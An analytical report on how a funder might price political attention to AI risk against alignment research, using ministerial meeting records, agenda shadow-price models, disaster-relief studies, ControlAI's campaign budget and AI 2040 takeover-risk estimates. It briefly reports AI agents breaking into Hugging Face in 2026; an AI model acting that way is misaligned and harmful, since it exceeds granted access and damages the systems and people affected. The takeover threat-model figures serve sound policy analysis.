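Meeting records are one of the few sources a funder can use to count attention without guessing. The count given earlier comes from the watchdog group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten.

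In Britain, lgonza and a co-author went through the published records of ministers' meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry, 314 of them at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led on AI policy. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in the same period, and none at that department. They also report 8.7 industry voices at the department for each one from outside industry, and 37 meetings for Google and its AI lab DeepMind compared with 28 for everyone outside industry. The 8.7 ratio must come from a different count, because 28 outside voices would then imply about 240 from industry, fewer than the 314 meetings.

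Pricing these meetings by pay again gives a small sum. If each of the 530 meetings lasted 45 minutes and a minister's hour costs £100, the ministers' time cost about £40,000, or two months of one researcher's time. Adding ten hours of preparation by officials for each meeting, at £25 an hour, raises the total to about nine months. The meeting lengths, the £100 rate and the ten hours are all guesses.

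The records are more useful for showing who gets the attention. One more meeting at the department would have added 0.3% to industry's total and about 4% to the total for everyone else. This is a reason to think that an advocate's first meetings with ministers would do more good than another company's. But the records usually give little detail about what was discussed, and an "AI-related" meeting may have been about planning permission for a data centre. lgonza also points out that MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, and that the records leave out special advisers' meetings and informal contacts. Ministers meet companies as part of their job, so the imbalance isn't proof of undue influence.

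Records can also be hard to compare over time. By October 2026 the government had abolished the department where most of these meetings took place, as Wired-GOV's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) mentions. A count for 2027 will have to follow the same work to wherever it moved, and a fall in meetings at one ministry may not reflect a fall overall.

### Staff and budgets at public institutes

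Some officials work on AI safety full time. The tally of September 2025 lists at least 85 people across the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable AI models, and its British and American counterparts. Together they work about 170,000 hours a year, nearly 13 times the hours in the congressional estimate. At $320,000 each, they would cost about $27 million a year. Government pay is probably lower than that, and the offices may have grown or shrunk since the tally.

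Including these staff would make political attention look much larger, but they are mostly a result of that attention. Politicians decided to set up the institutes, and the staff now work whether or not any minister is thinking about AI. A funder who counts both the hours ministers spent on the decision and the hours the staff have worked since is counting the same success twice. The 85 people are also already among the 500 non-technical staff in the tally, so a careless comparison could count them a third time.

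Institute staff also have some influence on politicians, because they brief ministers and publish findings that lawmakers quote. Those briefings are political attention, and the funder can include the ministers' hours in them without counting everyone who works at the institute.

A better way to include the institutes is to estimate how much a given amount of attention changes their prospects. Suppose the funder thinks a year of an institute employee's work does as much good as half a researcher-year. The work of the 85 staff is then worth 42.5 researcher-years a year, or $13.6 million. If a hearing reduces the chance that governments will close the institutes next year by one percentage point, the hearing is worth $136,000. This estimate depends on two guesses about the good done, but not on the length of the hearing or anyone's pay.

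Budgets can be as hard to find as hours. An institute usually has its own budget, but much government work on AI happens inside ordinary departments. According to Wired-GOV, the British government told a committee of MPs that its financial systems don't allow it to publish how much departments and public bodies spend each year on digital transformation. Spending on officials who work on AI risk for part of their week is probably at least as hard to identify.

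### Why pay is a poor measure of value

Pay measures what an hour of someone's time costs their employer. It is also a fair guide to what an extra hour is worth if those who need one can buy it at that price. This is roughly true of the officials who answer parliamentary questions, since a department can hire more of them, though not quickly. At the Department of Health and Social Care, the share of ordinary questions answered on time fell from 76% in summer 2025 to 60% the following spring, as the number of questions rose (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Chair to the Department of Health and Social Care* (2026)). But the number of MPs is fixed at 650 and the Senate has only one floor, so the value of time there depends on how scarce it is.

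The cost of answering an oral question in Parliament doesn't include the loss to MPs who miss their chance to ask one. In April 2000, an oral question cost the government £285 to answer and a written one £123, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. By that measure, an oral question is worth a little over two written ones. But MPs may table 20 written questions on any sitting day, while ministers have time to answer only a few questions aloud. Self reports that the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty wrote on X that only 3 of his last 87 oral questions had been selected.

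Salaries also change for reasons unrelated to the value of anyone's attention. MPs' pay rose 5% in April 2026, to £98,599, and the body that sets it cited growing abuse and heavier caseloads, according to HeadTopics. Under the hours-times-pay method, an hour of an MP's attention to AI became 5% more valuable that month. Most members of the House of Lords receive a daily allowance instead of a salary, so the same method puts a very low value on the time of the peers who make up nearly half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories.

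Pay also doesn't reflect seniority very well. The chair of the committee that decides whether an AI bill gets a hearing earns the same $174,000 as a newly elected member. Lobbyists' clients seem to value connections to senior senators more, since lobbyists who lost a connection to a senator lost more revenue if the senator had been senior. A funder could weight hours by influence, much as the Center for AI Safety counts a professor's hour as ten of a scientist's. But if the chair's two hours at the hearing counted 50 times over, the hearing's total would rise from 100 hours to 198, and about half of it would depend on a guess about one person's influence. Rank is also an unreliable basis for these weights, because the aide who writes the chair's briefing may have more effect on the bill than most of the members who vote on it.

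Hours spent blocking action also cost as much as hours spent helping. Suppose aides spend 300 hours supporting a bill on AI testing and 200 hours opposing it. At their rate of pay, the bill received $20,000 of attention. Subtracting the opponents' hours from the supporters' leaves $4,000, but this is still misleading if the chair then decides not to schedule the bill. That decision might take fifteen minutes and cost $22, yet it matters more to the outcome than the other 500 hours. Similarly, a written answer refusing a request for AI legislation costs the British government about as much as one agreeing to it.

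Subtracting every hour spent on blocking would also be wrong, because a senator who spends 100 hours stopping the federal override that Leading the Future wants may be protecting state safety laws the funder cares about. To decide whether to add or subtract each hour, the funder would need to know which bill it concerned and which side the person was on, and timesheets would rarely record either.

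## Estimating the shadow price of space on the political agenda

An hour on the Senate floor costs more than the salaries of the people in the room, because other bills lose that hour. Economists value a limited resource that nobody sells by its shadow price, the value of having one more unit. For the political agenda, the shadow price is what one more hour would be worth to whoever allocates the time.

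### The model

Suppose an agenda-setter, such as the leader of the Senate majority, has T hours to divide between issues. Let v_i(t_i) be the value that the leader gets from spending t_i hours on issue i. The leader chooses the hours that make

v_1(t_1) + v_2(t_2) + ...

as large as possible, while t_1 + t_2 + ... = T. If another hour on AI risk would be worth more to the leader than the last hour on the cost of living, the leader gains by moving an hour across. The gains run out when the last hour on each issue is worth the same. That common marginal value is the shadow price, λ.

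A simple choice is v_i = a_i ln t_i, where a_i is the weight that the leader gives to the issue. The marginal value of an hour is then a_i / t_i, as in the k/R rule for neglectedness. Setting this equal to λ for every issue gives t_i = a_i / λ, and since the hours must add up to T,

λ = (a_1 + a_2 + ...) / T

Suppose T = 100 hours, with a weight of 3 for the cost of living and 1 for AI risk. The price is 4/100 = 0.04 per hour. The cost of living gets 75 hours and AI risk gets 25. If a crisis then raises the weight on AI risk to 5, AI risk gets 62.5 hours and the price doubles to 0.08. The cost of living loses half its time, although the leader cares about it as much as before.

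The shadow price would also double if a recession raised the weight on the cost of living from 3 to 7, but AI risk's time on the agenda would then fall to 12.5 hours. A funder who knew only that the price had doubled couldn't tell whether AI risk had gained or lost time.

### From the leader's goals to dollars

The price of 0.04 is in units of the leader's own goals, such as re-election, party unity and favoured policies. The scale of these units is arbitrary, since weights of 300 and 100 would give the same 75 and 25 hours but a price of 4. The price can be converted into money only if the leader also trades time for money at a known rate.

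Suppose a senator could raise $4,000 by phoning donors for an hour, and is indifferent between doing that and spending the hour in debate when the shadow price of an hour is 0.04. The hour is then worth $4,000. After the crisis doubles the shadow price, it is worth $8,000, provided that the senator values a campaign dollar as much as before. But this is the value of the senator's own time. Floor time belongs to the whole chamber and a leader can't legally sell it, so it has no comparable dollar rate.

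*La organización de las legislaturas democráticas*, by the political scientist Gary Cox, defines the marginal cost of floor time as the sum of what all members give up when a session runs one day longer, such as time to campaign or run a business. If each of the 100 senators would pay $2,000 to go home a day earlier, and a day holds eight hours of debate, an hour costs them $25,000 in total. If a chamber keeps sitting until another day is no longer worthwhile, its shadow price of floor time would equal this cost. That is $250 per legislator-hour if all 100 senators attend and $5,000 if five do.

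This price still measures what an hour is worth to senators, whereas the funder wants less AI risk and cares little about when senators get home. Suppose the funder values t hours spent on AI risk at b ln t, with b fixed. When the crisis raises that time from 25 hours to 62.5, another hour becomes worth 60% less to the funder, while the leader's price doubles. If the crisis also makes each hour more productive, b rises and another hour may become worth more to the funder, but the leader's price gives no information about b.

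The shadow price also differs from the cost of getting a leader to move an hour from one subject to another. In the first example, the leader loses only about 0.001 by moving one hour from the cost of living to AI risk, a fortieth of the shadow price, because the gain on one issue nearly cancels the loss on the other. Moving ten hours loses the leader 0.093, about 90 times as much. A small shift may therefore be cheap to obtain even when floor time is very valuable, but the cost rises quickly with the size of the shift.

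### How scarce agenda space is

Important bills need a vote of the full chamber to become law, so they must all share the same limited floor time. Cox argues that if members could speak for as long as they liked, each would find it easier to delay a bill than to speed one up, and members would also use up time on speeches for their voters. Busy legislatures have dealt with this by giving a few office-holders special control over the agenda, as the House of Commons and the US House of Representatives did in the nineteenth century.

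Governments differ in how much control they have over the parliamentary agenda. Döring's *Parliaments and Majority Rule in Western Europe* compares 18 countries as their parliaments worked in the 1980s. The British government decided what the Commons would debate on about 170 sitting days a year, apart from 20 days for opposition parties and some for individual members. In the Netherlands the chamber set its own agenda. In Italy the party leaders had to agree unanimously, and when they didn't, the chamber's president decided. The shadow-price model suits Britain fairly well. In Italy no single actor's weights determined how time was divided, so there was no single price to estimate.

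Most proposals get no agenda time. In Switzerland, members put forward 426 motions between the winter of 1987 and the summer of 1990, and 35 reached the agenda. In the US, members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress and about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*.

The logarithmic formula never gives an issue zero time, because it makes the first minute on any issue infinitely valuable. Replacing ln t with ln(1 + t) allows an issue to get no time, which happens when its weight is below the shadow price. With 100 hours to divide between two issues weighted 3 and 1, the price is about 0.039, so a third issue with a weight of 0.03 gets nothing. An hour spent on it would be worth at most 0.03 to the leader. If AI risk is in that position, the shadow price overstates the value of an hour on it, even by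 the leader's standards.

Leaders also can't allocate all their hours freely. Congress has to renew programmes that are about to expire and respond to outside events, and *Agenda Setting in a Problem-Solving Legislature* (Adler and Wilkerson 2013) argues that these compulsory issues crowd out others. If they take 80 of the 100 hours, the weights of 3 and 1 apply only to the remaining 20. The price is then 0.2 instead of 0.04, and AI risk gets five hours. A serious enough incident could also make AI risk itself compulsory, so that it would no longer compete for those 20 hours.

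Some evidence suggests that leaders give more time to what matters more. *Beeinflussen Regierungen die parlamentarische Tagesordnung* examined plenary debates in two sessions each of the House of Commons and the German Bundestag and found no support for the claim that governments give important bills relatively less time.

The model describes changes in attention poorly. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones have argued since the early 1990s that attention moves in bursts. Legislatures can handle only a few subjects at once and leave the rest to specialists, sometimes for decades, until a crisis or a new way of describing a problem puts it on the main agenda. In the US budget they found many tiny annual changes, a few enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would predict. In the model, a 10% rise in the weight of a small issue brings nearly 10% more hours.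 If Baumgartner and Jones are right, it usually brings none and occasionally brings a great many. A price estimated in a quiet period would then be a poor guide to what happens in a burst.

### Disasters and other news

Nobody seems to have measured the shadow price of a legislature's time. The nearest thing is *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007). In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. US television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the victims got no American relief. About a year earlier, when less else was happening, a storm in India that killed 250 people made the news, and its victims got relief.

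Eisensee and Strömberg used 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002 to test whether this was a general pattern. The US gave relief in 19% of them, and network news covered around 10%. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so comparing covered disasters with uncovered ones would be misleading. The study therefore used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", which affect coverage but have nothing to do with how bad a disaster is. News pressure is the number of minutes that evening bulletins gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

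An extra 2.4 minutes on the top three news stories cut a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by 5 points and the chance of relief by 6. The Olympics might have distracted officials directly instead of through the news, but the result held when Eisensee and Strömberg left out the Games that had caused political disputes.

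Relief also becomes more likely as deaths rise, which makes it possible to work out an exchange rate. In their estimates, the chance of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of ln(deaths) and falls by 0.0078 for each minute of news pressure. To offset one extra minute, ln(deaths) has to rise by 0.0078 / 0.0442 = 0.176, which means about 19% more deaths. News pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes, so a disaster at the busiest time needed

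exp(0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42) / 0.0442) = 5.6

times as many deaths as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief. During the Olympics it needed about three times as many as on an ordinary day.

This rate comes from what officials did, so it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about the value of attention. But it shows only how officials responded. A death matters as much during the Olympics as at any other time, so a funder who used the rate to value lives would repeat the officials' mistake.

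The effect of news coverage can also be expressed in dollars. For most of the period, an ambassador who declared a disaster could immediately spend up to $25,000 on relief. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, so covering one of these was worth up to $17,000 in initial relief. For disasters in general, they think the effect is at most about 16 points, or $4,000. The value of a news story therefore depends heavily on how close the relief decision already was. The 68-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 25, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 20 points to nearly 100.

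The results may not carry over to AI policy. An ambassador can declare a disaster alone, without waiting for floor time, while an AI bill needs many people to act over months or years. Eisensee and Strömberg acknowledge that news may matter more in foreign policy, where voters have little direct experience, though they expect the same mechanisms to work in domestic policy.

Another of their findings goes against the model's assumption that time spent on one issue doesn't change the value of time spent on another. A disaster was about 7% more likely to make the news if the networks had covered a disaster of the same type on a different continent in the previous three days. If AI stories help each other in the same way, a cyberattack by AI agents could make it easier to get a hearing on loss of control, and attention to one AI issue wouldn't simply come at the expense of the others.

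### Lumps and thresholds

The model lets a leader shift time in one-minute steps, but a bill needs enough hours to get through all its stages. Suppose the leader has 100 hours, and three bills need 40, 40 and 30 hours and are worth 10, 9 and 6 to the leader. The best choice is to pass the two 40-hour bills, worth 19 together, and leave 20 hours unused. Ten more hours would let the leader pass the third bill and gain 6, but fewer than ten would add nothing. The average price of 0.6 per hour therefore misstates the value of each additional hour.

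Attention within an office may work the same way. In the earlier example of the security-audit proposal, 270 hours spread over all 535 offices might achieve little, but the same hours concentrated in 20 offices could win the proposal a sponsor. A shadow price would value both plans equally.

It is therefore risky to conclude from a low price that advocacy is useless. Below a threshold, another hour of advocacy has no value by itself, but it may still be needed to reach the threshold.

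### Riders

Many proposals avoid the queue by becoming part of a bill that has to pass, the best-known being the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets US military policy. The Affordable Care Act began as a seven-page bill on mortgage help for military personnel and ended up as 900 pages on health care. According to LegBranch, about half of all bills that become law do so inside other bills. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) found that more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own.

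A price based on the queue is therefore too high. If the 300 laws per Congress include only those that passed under their own numbers, the true total is about 600. A rider uses almost no extra floor time, but its supporters still have to persuade the larger bill's negotiators, who have limits on what they will accept.

AI policy has used this route, with mixed results. In late 2026, lawmakers from both parties wanted to use the defence bill to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that a proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips, while the version the House had passed had no comparable provision. A House committee had approved a separate bill on chip licences by 42 votes to 2 in January, but lawmakers still needed the defence bill.

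A rider that attracts notice can fail. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Casas and colleagues suggest that riders do well partly because few people see them, so lawmakers are more likely to judge them on their merits than along party lines. An extra hour of public attention may therefore harm a rider, in which case the price of agenda space should be negative.

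### Making more space

T isn't fixed either, because legislatures can delegate work. Cox's examples include delegation to committees, the executive, government agencies and regional assemblies. In Italy, committees can pass minor laws without a vote of the full chamber. In the US, the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules in November 2026 to certain chip shipments to overseas data centres, without a new law from Congress.

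State legislatures provide much more agenda space than Congress. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. That is about 12%, compared with about 3% of bills in Congress. A federal law that overrides state rules removes some of this space, which its opponents could reasonably count against it.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and some of them want a new committee for AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work, and Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint panel of both chambers. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a House panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that they value control over AI policy. A new panel would add hours for hearings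 and drafting, but its bills would still need floor time, which could become scarcer as more proposals arrived.

### The 2026 incidents

The AI incidents of 2026 show that political attention can move much faster than the agenda. On 4 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte as one of a growing number of AI frameworks in Congress. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of the largest models, on 23 July. By 24 August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was responding to the break-in by pressing for a committee to amend and vote on the act in September, and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

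The bill predates the incident, but the incident seems to have given at least one lawmaker a reason to want it sooner and stronger. Even so, on 19 November, nearly four months after introducing the bill, Trahan was still publishing outlines of a revised version. Ten days earlier, the Senate had used floor time to advance a different bill, on federal permits, by 73 votes to 25. That bill includes protections against rising electricity costs from data centres, an issue that affects household bills (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*).

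Voters may have combined the two subjects in the same way. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question doesn't separate fear of losing control of AI from dislike of a nearby data centre, so a leader who responded to the result might give AI risk very little extra time.

Chip export restrictions moved faster than the FRONTIER Act. A security scandal at Nvidia broke on 29 October, and by 23 November, 25 days later, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was citing the company's conduct as a reason for Congress to act. The restrictions could also be added to the defence bill. The FRONTIER Act's supporters had an incident too, but they were still rewriting the bill's text.

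An incident can multiply the hours a small issue gets while barely changing the shadow price of agenda space. Suppose AI risk starts with 1% of the agenda and an incident raises its share to 5%. If the other issues' weights still add up to 99, the weight of AI risk rises from 1 to 5.2 and the total from 100 to 104.2, so the price rises by only about 4%. The price doubled in the earlier example because AI risk already had a quarter of the agenda.

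The calendar probably has a larger effect on the shadow price, because bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends in early January. With weights of 3 and 1, cutting the remaining time from 100 hours to 25 raises the price from 0.04 to 0.16. The price falls again when the new Congress starts with two years ahead of it, so an advocate whose bill is ready in the November before a Congress ends faces a much higher price than one whose bill is ready the following February.

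The election also changes who sets the agenda. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, is due to become Speaker in January 2027, and he will weigh issues differently from the Republican leaders he replaces. A price estimated from how Republicans divided their time in 2026 would be out of date by then, even without another incident.

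## Converting through the expected reduction in AI risk

A funder can compare uses of money by how much each lowers the chance of catastrophe, without first pricing attention through lobbying fees, salaries or shadow prices. If $1 million of advocacy lowers that chance by 0.06 percentage points and $1 million of research lowers it by 0.03, a dollar of advocacy does as much good as two dollars of research. The same idea appeared in the hearing example, where the value of a law was the amount of research the funder would give up for it. But these reductions in risk can't be looked up, so every input is an estimate.

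### What political will is worth

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the technical safety group Redwood Research, has estimated the risk under a series of plans that assume different levels of political will. In Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development down. According to the CeSIA essay, he first put the chance of AI systems taking over at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

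In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario for Plan A in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. The non-profit's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the reason for a delay is to give society more time to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. Greenblatt's figure for Plan A is now about 19%, so the benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 26.

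Co-author Eli Lifland scored the plans in a supplement. The table takes his figures from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a consultant's summary that has already been corrected once. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the authors.

| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A slowdown that the US and China can verify, with research made public | 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
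| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US regulation and export controls buy some time | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. His co-authors' estimates of the risk under Plan A are fairly close, from 19% to 30%, but under Plan D Kokotajlo estimates 90% and Greenblatt 45%. They therefore disagree about the value of political will mostly because they disagree about how high the risk is without it.

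Their disagreement about Plan C matters more to an advocate. Greenblatt puts the risk under that plan at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put it at about 70%. If Greenblatt is right, a voluntary slowdown by one company achieves nearly all of the reduction in risk, and a treaty with China adds about one percentage point. If Kokotajlo is right, the treaty reduces risk by at least another 40 points. The one-point gap is probably too small, because the figures for Plans A and C come from different parts of the document and may rest on different assumptions. Even so, a funder who accepts Greenblatt's numbers should fund work on domestic rules and company practice, while one who accepts Kokotajlo's should fund work on a treaty.

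Others doubt that Plan A would work at all. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that attempting the plan would defeat its own goals. Hamamoto reports that Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, worries most that the deal would move too slowly and fall apart. The arms-control treaty New START lapsed in 2026 after being suspended in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A had an even chance of collapsing back into Plan D, Greenblatt's 26 points would become 13.

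Greenblatt has a better forecasting record than most people who make such estimates. He was the second most accurate AI forecaster of 2025 out of 413 entries, according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But nobody can check an estimate of the chance of takeover in a world that took Plan A, the way forecasters can check predictions about the coming year against events. Greenblatt's estimate of that chance has nearly tripled since he first gave it.

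His figures also leave out what political will costs. The head of CeSIA complains that the plans treat political will as fixed, when advocates are trying to change it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement made the related point that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will see AI by 2028 as a race to superintelligence, inseparable from relations with China, while most politicians currently see two unrelated subjects. To put a price on the move from Plan D to Plan A, the funder needs an estimate of what it would take to bring about that change.

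### ControlAI's $50 million plan

ControlAI has published such an estimate. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the chance of an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about 10% if the organisation had $50 million a year, and about 30% if it had $500 million. They call the $50 million figure very rough and say it could be anything from $30 million to $80 million.

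The money would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, enough to meet all of them within three to six months. Another six would focus on state legislators. ControlAI would more than triple its work in the UK and bring its work in the other G7 countries and the EU institutions up to its current UK level. About $16 million would pay for advertising space.

At around $9 per thousand views, the $16 million advertising budget would buy about 1.8 billion views, though plausible prices give anything from 700 million to 5.3 billion. Near the low end of that range, American adults would see the advertisements an average of about three times each. ControlAI thinks people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it, so it would probably concentrate on a tenth of adults and reach each of them about 30 times. It also expects its list of supporters to grow from 180,000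 to two million, and about 2% of them to act on any given request to contact a lawmaker.

Miotti and colleagues think campaigning for a ban would be cheap for its size because almost nobody wants to die, so the campaign would face less organised opposition than most. They say $50 million is at most a tenth of what other campaigns on major issues have cost. But their own examples cost only about four to eight times as much: about $400 million on abortion and $185 million on marijuana in 2024, and $220 million on a Californian ballot measure.

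None of these calculations produces the 10%. In a footnote, Miotti and colleagues say that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling, and they list six barriers that they considered:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- The low end of its estimates, such as views per dollar, holds up.
- The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if it takes more than a year.
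- Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most salient issues in the US and two or three other major countries.
- Governments that want a ban understand the reason for it well enough to act effectively.
- The major powers join the ban, or its members can deter those who don't.

A 10% chance of passing all six barriers requires about a 68% chance of passing each one once the previous ones have been passed. If the chance at each barrier is 50%, the chance of passing all six is 1.6%. The fourth barrier looks hard to pass, given how few Americans name technology in Gallup's open-ended question.

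When ControlAI posted the plan online, with the 10% in the title (which it later changed), one reader objected that the article gave no reason for 30% at the higher budget rather than 3% or 0.3%. Another asked for a forecasting record that would justify trusting the numbers. One author replied that two of them had guessed separately and both arrived at about 10% and 30%. He had begun by assigning a probability to each barrier, but stopped because adding more barriers pushes the total down without limit, and then went with his instinct. Such lists do have that problem, but two people who run the same organisation and share most of their information don't provide much of a check on each other.

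For an outside comparison, AI 2040's five authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, whoever brings it about. They group an indefinite halt, which is closer to what ControlAI wants, with everything else outside their five plans. It would be surprising if one organisation's $50 million a year bought a chance as large as the one they give the whole world of reaching Plan A.

### Dollars per point of risk

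If a ban would lower the risk of takeover by 26 percentage points, a 10% chance of a ban lowers the expected risk by 2.6 points. If that chance costs $50 million, each point costs about $19 million.

| Whose estimates | Risk under Plan D | Risk under Plan A | Fall in risk from a 10% chance of a ban | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, earlier | 45% | 7% | 3.8 points | $13 million |
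| Greenblatt, 2026 | 45% | 19% | 2.6 points | $19 million |
| Lifland | 75% | 28% | 4.7 points | $11 million |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 19–30% | 6.0–7.1 points | $7–8 million |

The calculation assumes that a ban works as well as Plan A. AI 2040 says a halt might be even better, but would probably collapse within a decade or so, with less progress on alignment to show for the delay. The calculation also assumes only one year of spending. ControlAI hopes to succeed "in the next few years", and three years of spending would triple every price in the last column.

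The table shows only how much people with largely similar views disagree. The next table starts from Greenblatt's current figures and makes each input ten times worse.

| Change | Cost per point |
|---|---|
| None | $19 million |
| The campaign costs $500 million in total | $190 million |
| The chance of a ban is 1% | $190 million |
| A ban lowers the risk by 2.6 points instead of 26 | $190 million |
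| Any two of these | $1.9 billion |
| All three | $19 billion |

The inputs can't all be ten times better, because a tenfold higher chance of a ban would make it certain, and the risk can't fall by more than its initial 45 points. Only the cost could plausibly be a tenth as large, which would lower the price to $1.9 million. The range therefore covers a factor of 10,000, most of it above ControlAI's estimate.

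Two further corrections raise the price. First, the world without a ban might not follow Plan D. If each plan's probability is the midpoint of the authors' range, Lifland's risks average about 61% instead of 75%, the ban is worth 33 points instead of 47, and his price rises from $11 million to $15 million. Second, political will may rise without the campaign. The blog Bayesian Investor suggests, with low confidence, that "fire alarms" are on track to scare governments into something like Plan A. If events alone give a 5% chance of a ban and the campaign raises it to 10%, the campaign adds only five points and the price doubles. The head of CeSIA disputes how much events do by themselves. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed strong hacking abilities, the officials he met became more interested in cybersecurity but went no further.

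If the chance of a ban rose in proportion to spending, a funder's $1 million would add 0.2 percentage points to it and reduce the risk by about 0.05 points. But ControlAI says it is underfunded for a real attempt, which suggests that small sums may add very little until other donors bring the total near $50 million. Beyond that level, each point of probability costs more, rising from $5 million for the first $50 million spent to $22.5 million for the next $450 million.

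### The same calculation for research

To calculate a ratio, the funder also needs the cost of lowering the risk by one percentage point through alignment research. Lifland's figures allow a crude estimate. Hamamoto reports that Lifland assumes 200 researcher-years of safety work during the critical period under Plan D and one million under Plan A. If this difference explains the whole fall in risk from 75% to 28%, and each doubling of researcher-years lowers the risk by the same amount, then each of the 12.3 doublings between 200 and one million lowers it by 3.8 points. The first doubling adds 200 researcher-years, which cost $64 million at $320,000 each, or about $17 million per point.

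By Lifland's numbers, a dollar spent on ControlAI's campaign does about 1.6 times as much good as a dollar spent on research. With the corrected price of $15 million, the ratio falls to 1.1, and with a 1% chance of a ban, research does more than six times as much good per dollar.

The estimate for research is too favorable, because Plan A also gives researchers 200,000 times as much computing power and six times as much time. If researcher-years account for only a third of the fall in risk, research costs $50 million per point. The estimate may also be too favorable because donors may not be able to add the kind of researcher it counts. The field already has about 600 technical staff, so Lifland's 200 probably includes only people with some influence over the leading models.

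A legislator-hour can now be valued in dollars too. ControlAI's 18 US advocates would spend about 1,350 hours a year with legislators if each held 100 briefings of 45 minutes, and the teams in other countries might bring the total to 3,000. If those hours deserve all the credit for Lifland's 4.7 points, each is worth about $26,000 of research, or four weeks of one researcher's time. Each costs about $16,700, since the $50 million includes advertising. The exchange rate e is above the cost c, so advocacy is a better use of the money than research. If the chance of a ban is 1%, e drops to $2,600, far below c, and research is the better use.

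### Alignment and governance as joint inputs

Adding up separate risk reductions assumes that alignment research does the same good whatever happens in politics. Economists use a production function to describe how inputs work together. A simple one is

Y = A^0.5 × G^0.5

where Y is safety, A the number of alignment researchers and G the number of governance workers. One more governance worker adds 0.5 × (A/G)^0.5, and one more researcher adds 0.5 × (G/A)^0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives the exchange rate:

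one governance worker = A/G alignment researchers

Based on the September 2025 count of 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, one governance worker is worth 1.2 alignment researchers. Counting only the 56 advocates in US AI governance raises this to 10.7. That figure is too high because the researchers are counted worldwide and the advocates only in the US. Using the 79 people at advocacy organisations worldwide gives 7.6.

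The k/R rule gave the same ratios. With equal exponents, the logarithm of Y is 0.5 ln A + 0.5 ln G, so the formula is equivalent to that rule and has the same weakness, which is that the answer depends on the exponents. If the exponents are 0.8 for alignment and 0.2 for governance, every ratio falls by a factor of four. A governance worker is then worth 0.3 researchers if there are 500 governance workers, and 2.7 if there are 56.

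The formula also treats the ease of replacing one kind of work with the other as fixed. A more general version lets it vary through the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights, the exchange rate becomes (A/G)^(1/σ).

| σ | One governance worker in researchers, G = 500 | One governance worker in researchers, G = 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
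| 1 (the formula above) | 1.2 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 115 |

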